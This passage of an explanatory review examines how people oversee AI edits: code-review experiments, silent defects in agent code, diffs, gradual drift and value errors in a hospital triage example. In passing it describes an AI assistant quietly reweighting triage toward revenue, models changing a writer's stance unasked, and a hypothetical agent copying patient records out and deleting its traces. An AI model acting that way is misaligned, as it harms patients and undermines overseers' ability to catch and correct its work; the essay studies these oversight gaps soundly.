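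When Fregnan and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the position of the bugs had affected them, about three quarters said no. But *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,355 developers in which 63.9% were concerned that the usual alphabetical order of files might make them miss bugs, and only 10.2% considered that order the best. A reviewer may therefore accept that people lose concentration toward the end of a long diff without suspecting that it has just happened to them.

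In ordinary projects, a file's position seems to matter less than in the experiment. Rahman and colleagues analyzed pull requests and found that the share of files that were later part of a bug fix rose from 56.7% for the first file in the list to 61.5% for the thirtieth. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that reviewers would comment on any given file by about 8.7%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on complicated code. The number of comments is therefore a poor sign of whether a review has worked.

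Reordering the changes might make delocalized defects easier to find. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli point out that review tools list files alphabetically, which leaves reviewers to work out how the changes are connected. They recommend placing related changes next to each other. In the triage policy, revisions 2, 5 and 6 belong together because they all depend on how the score measures benefit, but the assistant made two revisions about completing treatment between revisions 2 and 5.

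The experiment with 50 reviewers did not confirm this idea, though it is sensible. Participants found a median of 10.1 bugs per hour with the order predicted to work better and 7.0 with the order predicted to work worse. The means were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and results varied so much between people that chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had calculated that they would need at least 60 participants.

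Checklists have not shown a reliable benefit either. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) hired 70 developers from an outsourcing company and analyzed results from 67. Some reviewed code in their own way, some used a checklist, and others used a tool that led them through a checklist step by step. The ordinary checklist seemed to help people find bugs faster in one of two large changes. The step-by-step version seemed to help with a small change, but the effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for factors such as stress and hours already worked that day. The step-by-step version also made the session about half an hour longer.

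Participants found too few bugs for this to be a good test of checklists. They caught 12.5% of those in the small change, 7.5% in one large change and 2.4% in the other. Most of them did not regularly review code, and many had trouble answering questions about what the code did. A checklist can remind reviewers to look for something, but they still have to understand what they are looking at. An item such as "Does this change remove or redefine a criterion?" would direct reviewers to revisions 4, 5 and 6. But someone who had thought of that item in advance would already have a good idea of what could go wrong.

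In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, described by Fregnan and colleagues, an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug did not make reviewers overlook other types of bug, and it reminded them of problems they don't usually look for. Spadini and colleagues had expected such comments to draw attention to one type of bug at the expense of others, the opposite of what a good checklist does. Similarly, a comment that revision 5 changes the meaning of "benefit" might prompt the hospital's reviewer to also check the definition of "chance of completing treatment", though a comment that calls the revision harmless could have quite a different effect.

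### When an AI agent makes the changes

People reviewing an AI agent's code often receive code that runs and has already passed some tests. A silent defect is a fault that passes these visible checks without triggering a warning. The revenue formula would count as one, because the software sorts patients exactly as the revised policy specifies.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people successfully deal with silent defects. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that put its code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and had a silent defect in two. Participants had a written list of requirements for every task, and the researchers told them that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples,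 or question the agent.

They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate depends on which defects the researchers chose. It also rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among the most advanced, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Most people did more than run the required tests, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

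The 43 unresolved cases break down as follows:

| Where the review failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Checked a specific requirement, but not the one at fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In two thirds of these cases, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. The 39% figure slightly understates how often people noticed a problem, because it leaves out the four defects in the last row, which participants recognized but could not fix. Including them raises the figure to 45%. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often people objected to correct code, so we can't calculate d′.

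Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had resolved a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, and on average they were only slightly more confident when they had resolved the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for unresolved ones.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether its defects were resolved. Tasks with resolved defects took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. But people who found a defect also spent time repairing it, so another five minutes might not have been enough to find the missed defects.

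A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came directly after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect does fade that quickly, that would be discouraging for the hospital, where a reviewer might see many sound revisions between bad ones.

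The experiment provides a baseline for how people oversee an agent's code, but it did not compare diffs with finished files. A diff might not have made much difference in these tasks. The agent was writing new functions, so the diff would have marked nearly every line as added and looked much like the finished code. A diff is most useful when an earlier version already did what people wanted, as the hospital's original triage policy did. If the hospital had asked the assistant to write a policy from scratch, the diff would not have shown a deleted line about urgency.

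Professional developers use diffs to review agents' work, but they don't always read them closely. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi described going through an agent's changes file by file, as they would with a colleague's code. Another read and approved every line, because their colleagues rely on them to know exactly how the code works. Others were content to skim the changes, especially in prototypes.

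When developers asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review all of its code again because it might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. A diff from the previous version would reduce the amount they had to review, but reading only the latest changes makes it easier to lose track of how far the work has moved from the original.

Few of the developers looked at the agent's reasoning or action log while it worked. To save effort, many judged the work by the agent's plan or by whether the code passed the tests. Some trusted the agent most on the subjects least familiar to them. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if they agreed.

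These shortcuts are understandable because checking everything takes so much work, but none would help much in catching the triage assistant's mistake. The assistant planned to tidy the policy, as the hospital had asked. The software would pass a test of whether it sorts patients by score. A second agent might well choose price as a measure of benefit for the same reason the first did.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all of them were experienced users of AI agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which leaves far more code to review at once and probably makes the shortcuts more tempting.

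### Tracked changes in documents

Most people would review changes to the triage policy in a word processor that strikes out deleted words and highlights new ones. These tracked changes work like a diff, but results from code review may not carry over to them. An assistant can reword every sentence of a policy without changing its meaning, or change who gets a bed by replacing "must" with "may". Tracked changes mark both kinds of edits the same way, and the harmless rewording takes up far more of the page. A clean copy is easier to read, but someone who doesn't remember the original will not see that "must" was replaced.

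Software could instead draw attention to edits that change the content. InkSync, a text editor developed by Laban and colleagues, warns writers when an edit suggested by an AI model introduces new information. In the triage policy, such a warning could flag insurance approval in revision 4 and price in revision 5, since the original mentioned neither. The reviewer would then have to ask whether these criteria belong in the policy, because looking up the prices would only confirm that they are correct. Revision 6 removes urgency without adding anything new, so flagging it would require a separate warning for deleted criteria.

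## Whether small steps hide a gradual change

A reviewer who accepts each revision because it differs little from the last can end up with a document that nobody would have accepted as a single revision. For example, a rule that staff "must" see emergency patients within 15 minutes might become "should", then "should normally", then "should aim to". Each edit softens the rule only slightly, so none seems worth disputing. If people review this way, what they catch depends heavily on which earlier version the diff compares against.

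### A model of the problem

Suppose a revision moves a document some distance away from what the hospital wants. The reviewer perceives this distance plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and flags the revision if the perceived distance is more than 2 units.

If a single revision moves the document 3 units, the chance of a flag is

Φ(3 − 2) = Φ(1) = 0.84

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Six revisions of 0.5 units in the same direction also add up to 3 units. But the reviewer flags each of these with a probability of only Φ(0.5 − 2) = 0.07. If the six looks are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

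1 − (1 − 0.067)⁶ = 0.34

More looks also give the reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm. When nothing important has changed, the probability of a false alarm is Φ(−2) = 0.02 with one look and 0.13 with six. Splitting the change into steps therefore makes the reviewer miss more bad changes and object to more harmless ones.

A cumulative diff restores the single comparison of 3 units, however many revisions there were.

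| What the reviewer compares | Chance of catching the change | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Each of six versions with the one before | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| The final version with the original | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Each of six versions with the original | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The first and last rows make the fairest comparison because only the baseline differs. In both, the reviewer looks six times and raises the same number of false alarms. When the reviewer always compares with the original, the change on the screen grows from 0.5 to 3 units, and the reviewer has a 73% chance of objecting by the fourth revision.

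### What the result depends on

Small revisions add up to a large change only if they move the document in the same direction. Six revisions of 0.5 units in unrelated directions would typically leave it about 0.5 × √6 = 1.2 units from the original, a change that may not be worth catching.

Assuming that the looks are independent favors the reviewer, because someone who thinks "should normally" is harmless will probably think the same of "should aim to". If the noise were identical in every look, six looks would catch only 7%, the same as one look.

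Telling the reviewer to be stricter doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of 1 unit instead of 2, the reviewer would catch 89% of gradual changes but raise a false alarm in 65% of documents with no important change.

The most doubtful assumption is that a small diff is as hard to judge as a large one. In the code review experiment by Baum and colleagues, people found a larger share of the bugs in a small change than in large ones. If small diffs cut both the noise and the threshold to a little over a third, reviewers would catch about 84% of gradual changes in six separate looks, as many as with one cumulative diff, though still with more false alarms. It is unclear whether small diffs would help this much with value errors. A bug is often visible in the changed lines, but "should aim to" looks worrying mainly to someone who remembers that the earlier wording was "must".

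The model also overstates the advantage of cumulative diffs, because they contain the harmless rewording from all six revisions as well as the changes that matter. If each revision adds independent noise, the standard deviation rises to √6, or about 2.4 units. With the threshold set to give the same 13% false-alarm rate as six separate diffs, the cumulative diff would catch 54% of gradual changes. That is still better than the 34% caught by separate diffs, but the advantage is much smaller than in the model without accumulated noise.

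### Experiments on gradual misconduct

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported an effect much like the one in the model. In their first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. Participants could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

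For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. People approved 52% of them after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump.

Participants had a reason to approve estimates they didn't believe. Approving a $14 estimate paid 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten risk of a $5 penalty, so it earned 6 cents on average, while rejecting it earned nothing. In a second experiment, participants then estimated the amount themselves and earned money only for accurate answers. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump. The gradual rise seems to have changed what people believed, but not nearly enough to make them think $14 was right.

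These results are now weak evidence. Bazerman writes on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators describe the sources of the data in their joint papers, that Gino had a role in collecting the data for all four studies and that he himself never had access to the raw data. He also took part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results. In a message last updated in February 2025, he writes that he has lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stands by them. There seems to be no independent replication that supports the paper.

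A Harvard committee investigated allegations of research misconduct against Gino and delivered its *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* in March 2023 (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023). *Learning from an Academic Scandal*, a commentary from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, describes the evidence that she committed fraud in other work as overwhelming, and notes that she continues to deny wrongdoing. This does not establish that anyone falsified the data in the 2009 paper. But because a replication failed and a coauthor withdrew support for the paper, it is not a good reason to believe that gradual change gets past reviewers. The failed replication also does not show that people notice gradual changes as easily as sudden ones.

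An experiment with auditors can be relevant to the same worry, though it did not test gradual misreporting. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) asked about 80 auditors from two large accounting firms to rate the risk of fraud at a company whose controller, who oversees its accounts, had recorded a suspiciously low warranty expense. Some auditors read that the controller had also broken a minor rule by giving staff leftover marketing items, such as coffee mugs. Others read that the controller had decided against it. The average ratings were 4.66 and 4.59 on a scale from 0 to 7, so the broken rule made no clear difference. The auditors did react to the chief financial officer's manner, rating the risk at 5.19 on average when the officer was aggressive and unkind and 4.01 when the officer was kind.

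The auditors never saw misconduct grow over time, so the result suggests only that an earlier minor lapse may not make people more suspicious of what comes next. The auditors may have been right to ignore the lapse here. In a companion experiment, controllers and business students who had just chosen to break the gift rule were no more likely overall to expect other controllers to understate the expense than participants who considered the expense first.

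Experiments on people's own dishonesty don't settle the matter either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes research by Welsh and colleagues, who concluded that minor misdeeds lead to major ones. Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports on four experiments that provide evidence against this. Both articles concern how people come to misbehave, and an observer could notice every step of a gradual slide into misconduct.

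### Judging along the way or at the end

The threshold model assumes that the reviewer forgets each revision after approving it. Real reviewers may keep their doubts. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn distinguished between people who update a judgment after each piece of evidence and people who judge once, after seeing everything. In one version of their model, a person who updates step by step holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and adjusts it as follows:

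after bad evidence: new opinion = old opinion − α × old opinion × strength

after good evidence: new opinion = old opinion + β × (1 − old opinion) × strength

Here, α and β describe how sensitive the person is to bad and good evidence, and strength runs from 0 to 1. Bad evidence lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and good evidence raises a low opinion more than a high one, so the latest evidence has the most influence. Suppose α and β are both 1, and a reviewer's confidence that a policy is acceptable starts at 0.5. A reassuring revision with a strength of 0.6 raises it to 0.8, and a worrying revision of the same strength then lowers it to 0.32. If the worrying revision comes first, confidence falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68.

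Hogarth and Einhorn expected the earliest evidence to have the most influence on a single judgment made at the end of a short, simple series, because people start from that evidence and adjust too little. When the evidence is complex, people tend to update as they read even if nobody asks them to, which favors the latest evidence. In a long series, they gradually respond less to anything new, which favors the earliest evidence.

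Both kinds of order effect could mislead someone reviewing an AI assistant's edits. If the reviewer judges each revision in turn, a final round of spelling corrections could make a bad change just before it seem less serious. If the reviewer reads a short set of simple revisions and judges at the end, a sensible first revision could make the later ones look better. A cumulative diff doesn't show the order in which the assistant made the changes, although the reviewer still reads them in some order.

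These effects arise when some evidence is good and some is bad. If every revision is slightly bad, the step-by-step formula gives a more hopeful prediction than the threshold model. A reviewer who starts with a confidence of 0.9 and sees six worrying revisions, each with a strength of only 0.1, ends at 0.9 × 0.9⁶ = 0.48, because the doubts accumulate even though no single revision is alarming.

The threshold model gives a similar result if the reviewer adds up the perceived changes instead of forgetting them. At the same 13% false-alarm rate, this reviewer would catch 54% of gradual changes instead of 34%. Hogarth and Einhorn were modeling beliefs in general, so it is an open question whether people do this when they approve edits. A tool that requires a yes or no for each revision and then moves on probably makes adding up the changes harder.

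Gino and Bazerman also drew an analogy with vision, citing work by the psychologist Daniel Simons showing that people often fail to notice gradual changes in what they see. The finding is more relevant to clean copies, where the reviewer has to rely on memory, than to diffs, which mark every change.

### How documents drift when AI edits them

Small steps add up only if AI edits tend to push a document in a consistent direction, and there is some evidence that they do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models and compared the results using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

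The students' revisions made small shifts in many directions. The models made larger shifts, mostly in the same direction as one another, even when told to make minimal edits or correct only grammar. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. After a grammar edit, the conclusion was that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", a change of stance the student had not asked for.

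Abdulhai and colleagues measured only one round of editing, so they did not show that the shift keeps growing over further rounds. Embeddings also pick up differences in style, and a large shift doesn't always mean the writer would object.

Over longer series of edits, the damage often happens in a few large drops. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* reports that three of the best models from early 2026 lost or corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 edits. Across the models tested, about 80% of the damage came from a few severe failures, in which a document lost at least 10 points out of 100 in a single round (one edit and its reversal). In other rounds, the models preserved the content almost perfectly.

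This conflicts with the model's assumption of equal steps. If the 3 units consisted of one revision of 2 units and five of 0.2, a reviewer who compares each version with the previous one would catch the change 58% of the time, up from 34%. So step-by-step review may work better in practice than the model suggests, at least for lost or garbled content. But the best models mainly corrupted content instead of deleting it, and a plausible wrong entry is harder to spot than a gap. The study also doesn't show whether changes in a document's priorities happen in similarly large steps.

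Drift can also slow down or stop. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article about library renovations through 100 AI relays, telling the model each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, only about 9 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the losses occurred in the first 20 relays. Names and places lasted longer than figures, quotations and expressions of doubt. In another part of the study, which used texts with competing arguments, strong arguments survived while weaker but valid ones disappeared.

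Readers of texts that had been relayed 100 times rated them as more credible and polished than readers of the originals rated those, but they remembered fewer facts and saw less balance. This suggests a weakness in reviewing only the final output, since the text became more persuasive as it lost information. However, an instruction to pass on the important parts invites a model to leave things out, unlike the usual request to edit a policy.

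Studies of repeated rewording give mixed results. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information becomes distorted when models repeatedly process their own output, mainly by translating it. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased texts 15 times in a row and settled into cycles of similar versions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that texts can either keep diverging or fall into cycles. A cycle limits how much a text changes, but every version in it could contain the same value error. Once a text is in such a cycle, a diff from the previous version would show only harmless rewording.

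### Choosing the version to compare with

People can dislike the overall result of many edits when they can see the original. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), annotators compared documents with versions that AI models had revised in up to ten steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it inserted so much text that the meaning drifted and people rated its revisions lower. The annotators were rating quality, not looking for value errors, and they had no step-by-step diffs as an alternative, so the case for cumulative diffs still rests mostly on the arithmetic above.

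Designers can also train an AI editor to preserve a text's meaning. *RLDE* (2026) describes an editor that kept 93% of the meaning when its training penalized losing it. Without this penalty, the editor kept 62% and cut the text to about half its length. The shortened version improved more on a readability score, so someone who saw only the final output might well have preferred it. A general penalty for lost meaning would not necessarily protect the hospital's priorities, because replacing "must" with "may" changes very little of a long policy.

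A cumulative diff needs a suitable original, ideally the last version whose priorities a responsible person checked. If the tool resets the original every time someone accepts a revision, the cumulative diff becomes an ordinary one, and small steps can again hide a gradual change. Even one reset halfway through lowers the chance of catching the drift from 84% to 52%, because the reviewer sees two changes of 1.5 units instead of one of 3.

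Never resetting the original also causes a problem, because the diff fills up with changes that people have already approved for good reasons. One compromise is to use a recent version for routine review and to compare the most important passages, such as the triage policy's rule that urgency comes first, with a fixed original.

A cumulative diff shows only the difference between two versions, so it can miss actions taken between them. If an AI agent copies patient records to an outside server and then deletes its temporary files, the hospital's documents may look the same as before. The reviewer would need the action log to discover the copying.

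## Whether value errors are caught like factual errors

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to find wrong sums, false claims or bugs, which can be checked against a correct answer. But two reviewers who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether expected benefit should affect a patient's place in the queue, as revision 2 of the triage policy proposes.

Reviewers also judge revisions by their own values. Someone who thinks beds should go to the patients who would benefit most will see nothing wrong with revision 2, however clearly a diff marks the change.

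People who like a conclusion may also not check the reasons for it. This happens with factual questions too, but in mathematics a right answer is some evidence that the steps were sound, while liking a moral conclusion shows only that it fits the reader's own values.

### Moral verdicts with flawed reasoning

The experiment by Park and colleagues comes closest to testing this last worry. Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the benchmark's label and half contradicted it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In other cases, the researchers had removed a sentence the verdict depended on, reversed a claim so that the reasoning contradicted itself, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

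The table shows how many people said the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The d′ values use the rate for sound reasoning, 15.5%, as the false-alarm rate.

| Reasoning | Flagged | d′ | Flagged when verdict matched the label | Flagged when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 55% | 82% |
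| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 51% | 78% |

People found contradictions and invented details fairly well but missed most omissions. The last two columns show that they also treated the verdict as evidence about the reasoning. When the verdict went against the benchmark, and so probably against most people's moral views, they flagged more chains of every kind, including 27% of the sound ones. They also got worse at telling flawed chains from sound ones. For omissions, d′ was about 1.25 with a matching verdict and 0.56 with a contrary one, though each percentage comes from only about 100 people.

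Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.82), and both tended to be lower among people who had flagged an error (correlations of −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust). People who missed an error averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning. People who flagged one averaged 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

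These correlations don't show that agreement reduces attention, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. The question about errors always came first, so finding an error may have lowered the later ratings.

People also flagged fewer chains when the wording was more confident. They flagged 50.4% of chains with cautious wording such as "might", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording such as "without doubt", while agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed chains, so they seem to include the sound ones. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to flag anything, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

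This experiment had no group that saw only the verdicts, and its planted errors were in the reasoning, not the values. A participant who found the verdict abhorrent but the logic sound should have answered that there was no error. The results suggest how well people check arguments about moral questions. The hospital's reviewer has to do that too, but must also notice when a sound argument starts from the wrong priority.

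### What an output leaves out

Omissions are probably the most important of these faults for value errors, because a policy can go wrong by no longer mentioning someone who matters as well as by stating a bad priority. Suppose the hospital's policy says that staff reassess waiting patients every hour, but reassess young children, people with dementia and anyone else who might not report getting worse every 15 minutes. The AI assistant shortens this to "Staff reassess all waiting patients every hour."

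The new sentence is clear and consistent, and the word "all" makes it sound fair, but it drops the patients who most need someone to check on them. In its reasoning, the assistant might mention only that it merged two overlapping rules, which is true. A reader who does think of the children may assume that nurses watch them more closely anyway. Park and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own result: people sometimes think a missing step is too obvious to mention.

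A diff has a clear advantage here because it shows the deleted sentence that names these patients. It can't do this for people whom neither version of the policy mentions. If the assistant adds a rule that patients must confirm their place in the queue with a phone app, patients without a smartphone lose their place, and the reviewer has to think of them unprompted with either display.

When the researchers looked for the same three faults in ordinary reasoning from six AI models, omissions were the most common. They also seem to leave people's confidence intact. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and still gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other two faults. (An appendix to the paper gives even higher figures for omissions, 35% and 42%, depending on the verdict.)

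Asking about omissions helps reviewers catch them, at least when the reviewer is another AI model. When researchers asked a model only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, it flagged 31% of the omissions and 20% of the sound chains. When they defined all three faults for it, it flagged 79% of the omissions and still 20% of the sound chains. When they told it to look specifically for a missing premise, it flagged 90% of the omissions but also half of the sound chains. Defining all three faults therefore separated omissions from sound chains better than asking specifically about a missing premise (d′ was about 0.35, 1.65 and 1.28 for the three prompts, in order).

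Nobody tried these instructions on people. If people respond similarly, the hospital could ask its reviewer whether the new policy contradicts itself, includes anything made up or leaves anyone out. A reviewer told only to look for forgotten groups would find more of them, but might also wrongly flag sentences that had only been shortened.

### When readers and experts apply a norm differently

A written norm doesn't always settle which answer is correct. Wikipedia has a detailed policy that articles must keep a neutral point of view, with tutorials, examples and many years of past decisions. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models apply this policy as the site's editors do.

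The researchers had GPT-4, now an old model, rewrite 200 passages that editors had already corrected for biased language. It removed about 79% of the words the editors had removed, but only about 37% of its deletions matched theirs. Counting additions as well, it changed an average of 13.9 words per passage, compared with the editors' 3.8. The editors mostly deleted words, while the model added more than it deleted.

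The researchers then showed 147 crowdworkers some of the original passages, each with an editor's rewrite and an AI rewrite. Both rewrites had their changes marked, and participants didn't know which one was the AI's. They chose the AI version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also usually found it more fluent, which may have influenced their judgment of neutrality.

The model that wrote these AI rewrites had instructions to change only what was necessary, but it still made many changes to grammar and style. Participants hardly seemed to mind. When asked whether a rewrite had removed information for reasons other than neutrality, they said yes for about 40% of the editors' versions and 41% to 42% of the AI's. Every participant saw the changes marked, so the experiment can't show whether the marks made a difference. But seeing the revisions was clearly not enough to make people side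 with the community's experts.

An AI edit can differ from the editor's without being a failure. One passage said a clinic "can treat" certain conditions with herbal medicine. The editor changed this to "treats", which makes the clinic's methods sound more reliable. The AI versions said the clinic "claims to treat" them or "provides services", and the researchers thought the AI had arguably applied the policy better. In another passage, though, an AI version replaced the word "noted", used to praise a photographer, with a longer phrase that was just as biased.

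A study that scores people against the editors' decisions will count some reasonable preferences as errors. For the hospital, the risk is that an outside reviewer prefers the assistant's smoother policy even though the board would reject it. The reviewer needs to know how the board has decided past cases, because the wording of the policy may not be enough.

### Discriminatory recommendations

Experiments on discrimination are closer to testing value errors, because a recommendation can violate the standards of the people responsible even if every fact about the applicant is correct. They also show whether people act on what they notice.

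In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job applicants with a simulated AI that was often racially biased. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates in each of four rounds, and four of the five were qualified and had equal credentials. Candidates' names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated their race. Participants worked without AI in the first round and saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations in the others.

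The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people making hiring decisions showed little bias without AI, but followed a severely biased AI's choices around 90% of the time. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes from the experiment that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate AI bias. But it is unclear from the 90% figure whether participants overlooked the bias or noticed it and went along.

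The bias was also hard to object to in any single case. If the candidates are equally qualified, choosing one over another is not a mistake, and the unfairness is in who keeps getting chosen. A reviewer can find a wrong sum by checking it alone, but may have to compare many decisions to find this kind of value error. Someone who sees one recommendation at a time could miss it even with a full explanation of each.

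Telling people about the bias doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from an AI that used both.

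The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The AI also showed a grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs for being a man or two minus signs for being a woman. The professionals still followed this AI as often as others followed the fair one. They slightly favored women when they had no AI, but favored men when they used the discriminatory one.

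Participants often went against both AIs. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they didn't resist the discriminatory AI any more than the fair one. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and this preference influenced their choices about equally with and without an AI.

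Some of them may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI than they did by making their own choices. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. If the hospital's reviewer knows that the new triage policy raises revenue and assumes management wants this, a clearer display won't make the reviewer object.

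All the AI advice in this experiment came with explanations, so we can't tell what effect the explanations had. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) compared AI recommendations with and without explanations. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes, so it tended to take male teachers for professors and female professors for teachers. One group saw only the recommendations. Two others also saw highlighted words that had supposedly led to each recommendation, which were gendered words for one group and job-related words for the other.

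Every group saw the same recommendations, but the highlighted words changed how people responded to them. People who saw gendered words highlighted went against the stereotype more often, for example by classifying more women as professors, while those who saw job-related words highlighted followed it more often. Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate or better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

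Highlighting gendered words still made the final decisions fairer in one sense, because mistakes fell more evenly on men and women. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted, but their overrides were no more accurate. In signal detection terms, the highlighting made people more willing to object but no better at telling when the AI was wrong.

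The job-related words are more worrying for the hospital, because an AI can reproduce a stereotype through words that look relevant and then reassure people with its explanation. "Insurance approval" might alarm a reviewer who sees it in revision 4, but the finished policy calls the result a "care completion score", which sounds like something a hospital should care about.

An explanation that names the value at stake might work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to decide whether to grant parole. Participants decided without help, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the AI was toward an ethnic group. The researchers measured bias by giving parole candidates of different races and sexes identical criminal histories.

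Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone. Adding the charts to the recommendations improved fairness only marginally, so much of the gain may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced to favor no group. The researchers had also generated the bias shown on the charts at random. Participants therefore had no discriminatory recommendations to catch, and the charts could not have helped them decide which recommendations to reject. At most, the result suggests that a reminder about fairness makes people's own decisions slightly fairer.

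### Judging the result and judging the reasons

People may also catch some value errors more easily than factual ones, even from the final output alone. Most people need a calculator or a reference book to check an AI's facts, but they already have opinions about what is fair.

The experiment by Park and colleagues offers some support for this. People rated their agreement at 5.86 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound and the verdict matched the benchmark's label, but at 2.54 when the reasoning had no planted faults and the verdict contradicted the label. Coherent reasoning toward an unpopular moral conclusion did not persuade most people to accept it. The reasoning might still have raised their agreement a little, but testing that would have required a group that saw only the verdicts.

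People can also judge finished decisions quickly if they know the standard. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) asked people to review a company's pay decisions for possible gender discrimination. Participants first learned from examples that employees deserved a raise if their three performance scores averaged more than 3.5. They had to predict 18 of 20 decisions correctly before they could continue. They then saw 256 close cases, each with the employee's name, portrait, scores and the decision, but no reasons for it.

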